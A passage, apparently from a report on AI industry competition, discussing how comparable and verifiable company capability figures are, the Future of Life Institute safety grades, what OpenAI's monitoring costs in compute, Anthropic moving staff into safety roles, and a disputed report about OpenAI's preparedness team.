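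Companies that want to pace each other need to see each other's progress. OpenAI proposes common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. A rival could therefore still build a hidden lead, which makes pacing difficult.

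### What companies disclose about safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received a D or a D−. The companies nearer the front of the race did better, as the small model with a head start would predict.

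The grades don't show that being ahead caused the difference. They depend partly on how much companies publish about their policies, and a company with more money and staff can publish more. Anthropic's founders also made safety part of its purpose from the start, before the company was ahead. A better test would track the same company's practices as its rank changed.

The grades also don't measure spending, and companies say very little about it. In one of the few figures available, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power it needs. If that applied to everything a company ran and its total computing power stayed the same, monitoring would use a sixth of that power, and a training run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. Gan assumed 5 per cent for safety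 research, but the two figures measure different things, because watching a model for bad behaviour doesn't necessarily teach anyone how to build a safer one.

OpenAI has also said it is devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, but did not say how much. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Without the total number of staff doing that work before and after the move, the figure doesn't show what share of the company's effort goes into safety.

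Even a team's existence can be disputed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The auditors that companies accepted under the White House Accord could in principle check such claims, but the accord doesn't set a minimum for safety spending.
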